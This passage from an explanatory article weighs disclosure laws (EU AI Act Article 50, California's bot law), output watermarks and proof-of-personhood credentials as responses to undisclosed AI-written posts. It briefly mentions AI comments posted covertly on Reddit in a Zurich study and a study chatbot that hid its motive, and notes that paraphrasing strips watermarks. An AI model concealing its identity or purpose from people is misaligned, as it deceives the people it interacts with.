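If readers can't identify machines, the law can require disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot suppliers must design their systems to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it, though systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Anyone who uses AI to write published text on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

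California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law covers accounts that run almost entirely without a person, so an operator who approves every post might not be covered. The Zurich researchers approved every comment, and they weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election.

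Such laws let authorities act without proving that a post is false, and they make honest companies' chatbots easy to recognise. But covert operators are unlikely to comply, especially from abroad. The technical marks are also fragile. Paraphrasing a text can remove them, some models don't add them, and a short comment has little room for a statistical pattern hidden in the choice of words.

Labels can help the operators who ignore them, because readers used to seeing labels on AI text may take unlabelled text as human. Enforcing labels can also threaten privacy, because an anonymous user accused of being a bot may have to reveal who they are to prove otherwise.

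A label also does not reveal motive, which the chatbot in the study by Velez and colleagues kept hidden. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude from the Reddit comments that disclosure rules are not enough and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

### Proof of personhood

Another approach is to have people prove that they are human. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before and gives them one digital credential. With suitable cryptography, the holder can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name. The website receives a code specific to that person and that site, so it can refuse a second account from the same person, but two sites can't use their codes to link that person's accounts.

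The argument for these credentials is that they would work however well machines write, because they limit the number of accounts each person can have instead of judging the text. Someone who wanted 1,000 accounts would need credentials from 1,000 people.

People who hold credentials could sell or rent them. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, 1,000 credentials would cost $20,000, which is little for a government. A state that issues credentials could also issue them to as many imaginary citizens as it liked. And a credential shows only that a person opened the account, not that a person writes the posts.

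The privacy risks depend on the issuer. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that they haven't registered before. If that data leaks, people can't change their irises as they would a password. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting such data there. Checking identity documents avoids the scan, but excludes people who have no documents or are afraid to show them to a government.

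A limit of one account per person would also affect people with good reasons to keep two, such as someone who discusses politics under one name and an abusive relationship under another. Websites could make the credential optional and show a badge beside verified accounts, but people without a badge might then face more false accusations of being bots.

Credentials would not have exposed the Social Research Center either. Its employees in Latin America were real people and could have verified their accounts honestly. To discover the deception, someone had to find out who was paying them.
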